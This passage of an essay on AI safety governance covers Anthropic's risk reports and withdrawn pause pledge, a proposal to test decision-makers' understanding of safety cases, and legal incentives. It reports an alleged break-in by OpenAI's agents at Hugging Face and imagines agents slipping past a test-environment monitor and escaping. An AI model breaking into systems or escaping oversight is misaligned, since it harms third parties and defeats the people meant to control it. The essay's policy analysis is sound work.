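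The test results therefore seem to have influenced the release, while the formal risk report accompanied it. A short memo about the model's hacking skill might have led to the same decision. This supports testing, but it is little evidence that a long argument about overall risk changes what executives do. A company may also restrict a release for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, and outsiders cannot see how much these mattered.

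A document may also arrive too late to affect a decision. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months, but Mowshowitz points out that the company was releasing a model about every two months. At that pace, it could release one or two models between full reports. Anthropic promises to update the last report's analysis when it releases a significantly different model. This helps if staff finish the update while executives can still change their minds.

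### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Nick Joseph, then its head of training, said in an interview that a company unable to meet this standard should pause and concentrate on safety. Greenblatt pointed out that the detailed rules were weaker. They did not specify safeguards for the most dangerous future models, and they allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements if a competitor was going ahead without adequate safeguards.

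In February 2026, version 3 withdrew the commitment. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. It kept a narrower promise to put safety first if it is in the lead, and it plans to match competitors' safety measures where those are strong. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have a say over large advances in capability.

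Mowshowitz objects that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. He also worries that Anthropic has dropped the preparations that would make a pause practical, so executives might not seriously consider one even if the evidence justified it.

The change fits Greenblatt's prediction, but the written commitment still had some effect. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge, and Anthropic had to explain itself in public. A company that had never made a written promise could have continued without the news coverage or the public explanation.

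SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code also allows a company to revise its criteria if it sends the AI Office the revision and explains the reasons. Both make it harder to abandon a standard quietly, but neither fixes the standard in advance.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

An executive who would act on bad news may still fail to notice it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way to check for this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that companies in a hurry, increasingly with help from AI, can produce safety cases that read well but that nobody responsible for the decision understands.

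Under their proposal, the decision-maker signs a statement claiming to understand the matter well enough to decide. The claim covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and the reasons for considering this option instead of another. The decision-maker then has to support the claim by passing tests such as these:

- explaining the argument without notes to a colleague, who must then be able to restate it
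- finding an error that an expert has planted in the safety case
- predicting in writing which claims would fail if, for example, a safeguard proved unreliable or the developer updated the model.

Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and mark which items the decision depends on. An executive may need only a test's result, without knowing how the test works. But if the approval depends on an assumption the executive cannot assess, the executive should not decide until someone resolves the doubt or the executive gives a good reason for trusting an expert.

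In the payments example, an expert could delete the sentence about euros and see whether the finance director asks which currencies the trial covered. If the director approves the document without asking, they have been persuaded by an argument that left out its main weakness. The expert could also ask the director what would happen if the company moved half its suppliers to euros. A director who understands the case would predict that the evidence no longer covers most of the payments, or at least ask for the figures.

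Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised the tests for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics firm, but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. When writing the statements, the team member who took on the safety argument admitted to understanding only what role the oversight controls' claimed performance played, although the decision depended on that performance. The same person was uneasy about how complete the argument seemed, since a well-built argument can make readers feel they understand it before they do.

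The proposal is harder to apply in a large company. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each may have good reason to trust the next without anyone checking the whole argument. The paper leaves open how an executive should justify relying on so many people in turn.

An executive could pass the tests, understand the danger perfectly, and still release the model to keep up with a competitor. To find out whether executives would delay a release, a company could ask them to write down, before the evaluation results arrive, which results would make them delay. If they cannot name any, the safety case will not change their decision. If they name one and then proceed when it occurs, the board can ask what changed.

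### Investors and courts as readers

Investors and courts now also read what AI companies write about risk. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public now includes its statement that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

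Investors may not want what a safety regulator wants. Learning that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research may lead a regulator to demand better safeguards and an investor to buy shares. American securities law also lets investors sue over important facts that a company misstated or left out when it sold its shares. This encourages companies to list risks at length, but a reader can't tell from a long list which dangers the company considers likely.

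Courts create a different pressure, because lawyers in a case about foreseeable harm will want to know what the company knew beforehand. A risk report that described the danger helps show that the harm was foreseeable. If the company's safety case called the danger very unlikely, opposing lawyers will look for internal messages in which staff said otherwise.

Whether this favours candour or silence depends partly on what the company does next. Suppose engineers suspect that a monitor misses some attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment. They could leave the suspicion uninvestigated, confirm and record the fault without repairing it, or record it and repair it. If agents later escape and cause harm, the record of an ignored fault would be the most damaging in court. A record of a prompt repair would help show that the company took care. If the engineers never investigated, plaintiffs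 would have to argue that a reasonable company would have investigated.

Liability encourages a company to be open about faults it intends to fix. But it may discourage staff from looking for faults that would be expensive to fix, which are often the ones a decision-maker most needs to know about.

SB 53 has mixed effects on this incentive. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest estimate that proves wrong should be safer than a confident claim with no support. Saying nothing is also risky, because companies must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years and may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. But the law does not specify which tests a company must run.

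SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz wonders whether this is why Anthropic now describes many of its safety plans as goals instead of commitments. The maximum fine is $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so a lawsuit over actual harm could matter much more.

Governments can give companies more reason to look for faults. The EU code requires up-to-date tests, including open-ended ones meant to find unexpected behaviour, so a company that follows it cannot as easily avoid awkward questions. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws do not require developers to have an audit, but that having one can help reduce their liability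 for harm.

Protecting companies that report incidents is harder. Australia did not say in its announcement whether the government could use a company's incident report against it, though the review published that day recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Full immunity would let a company report a fault without fixing it. If protection lapsed unless the company fixed the fault by an agreed date, it would encourage staff to look for problems without excusing executives who ignore them.
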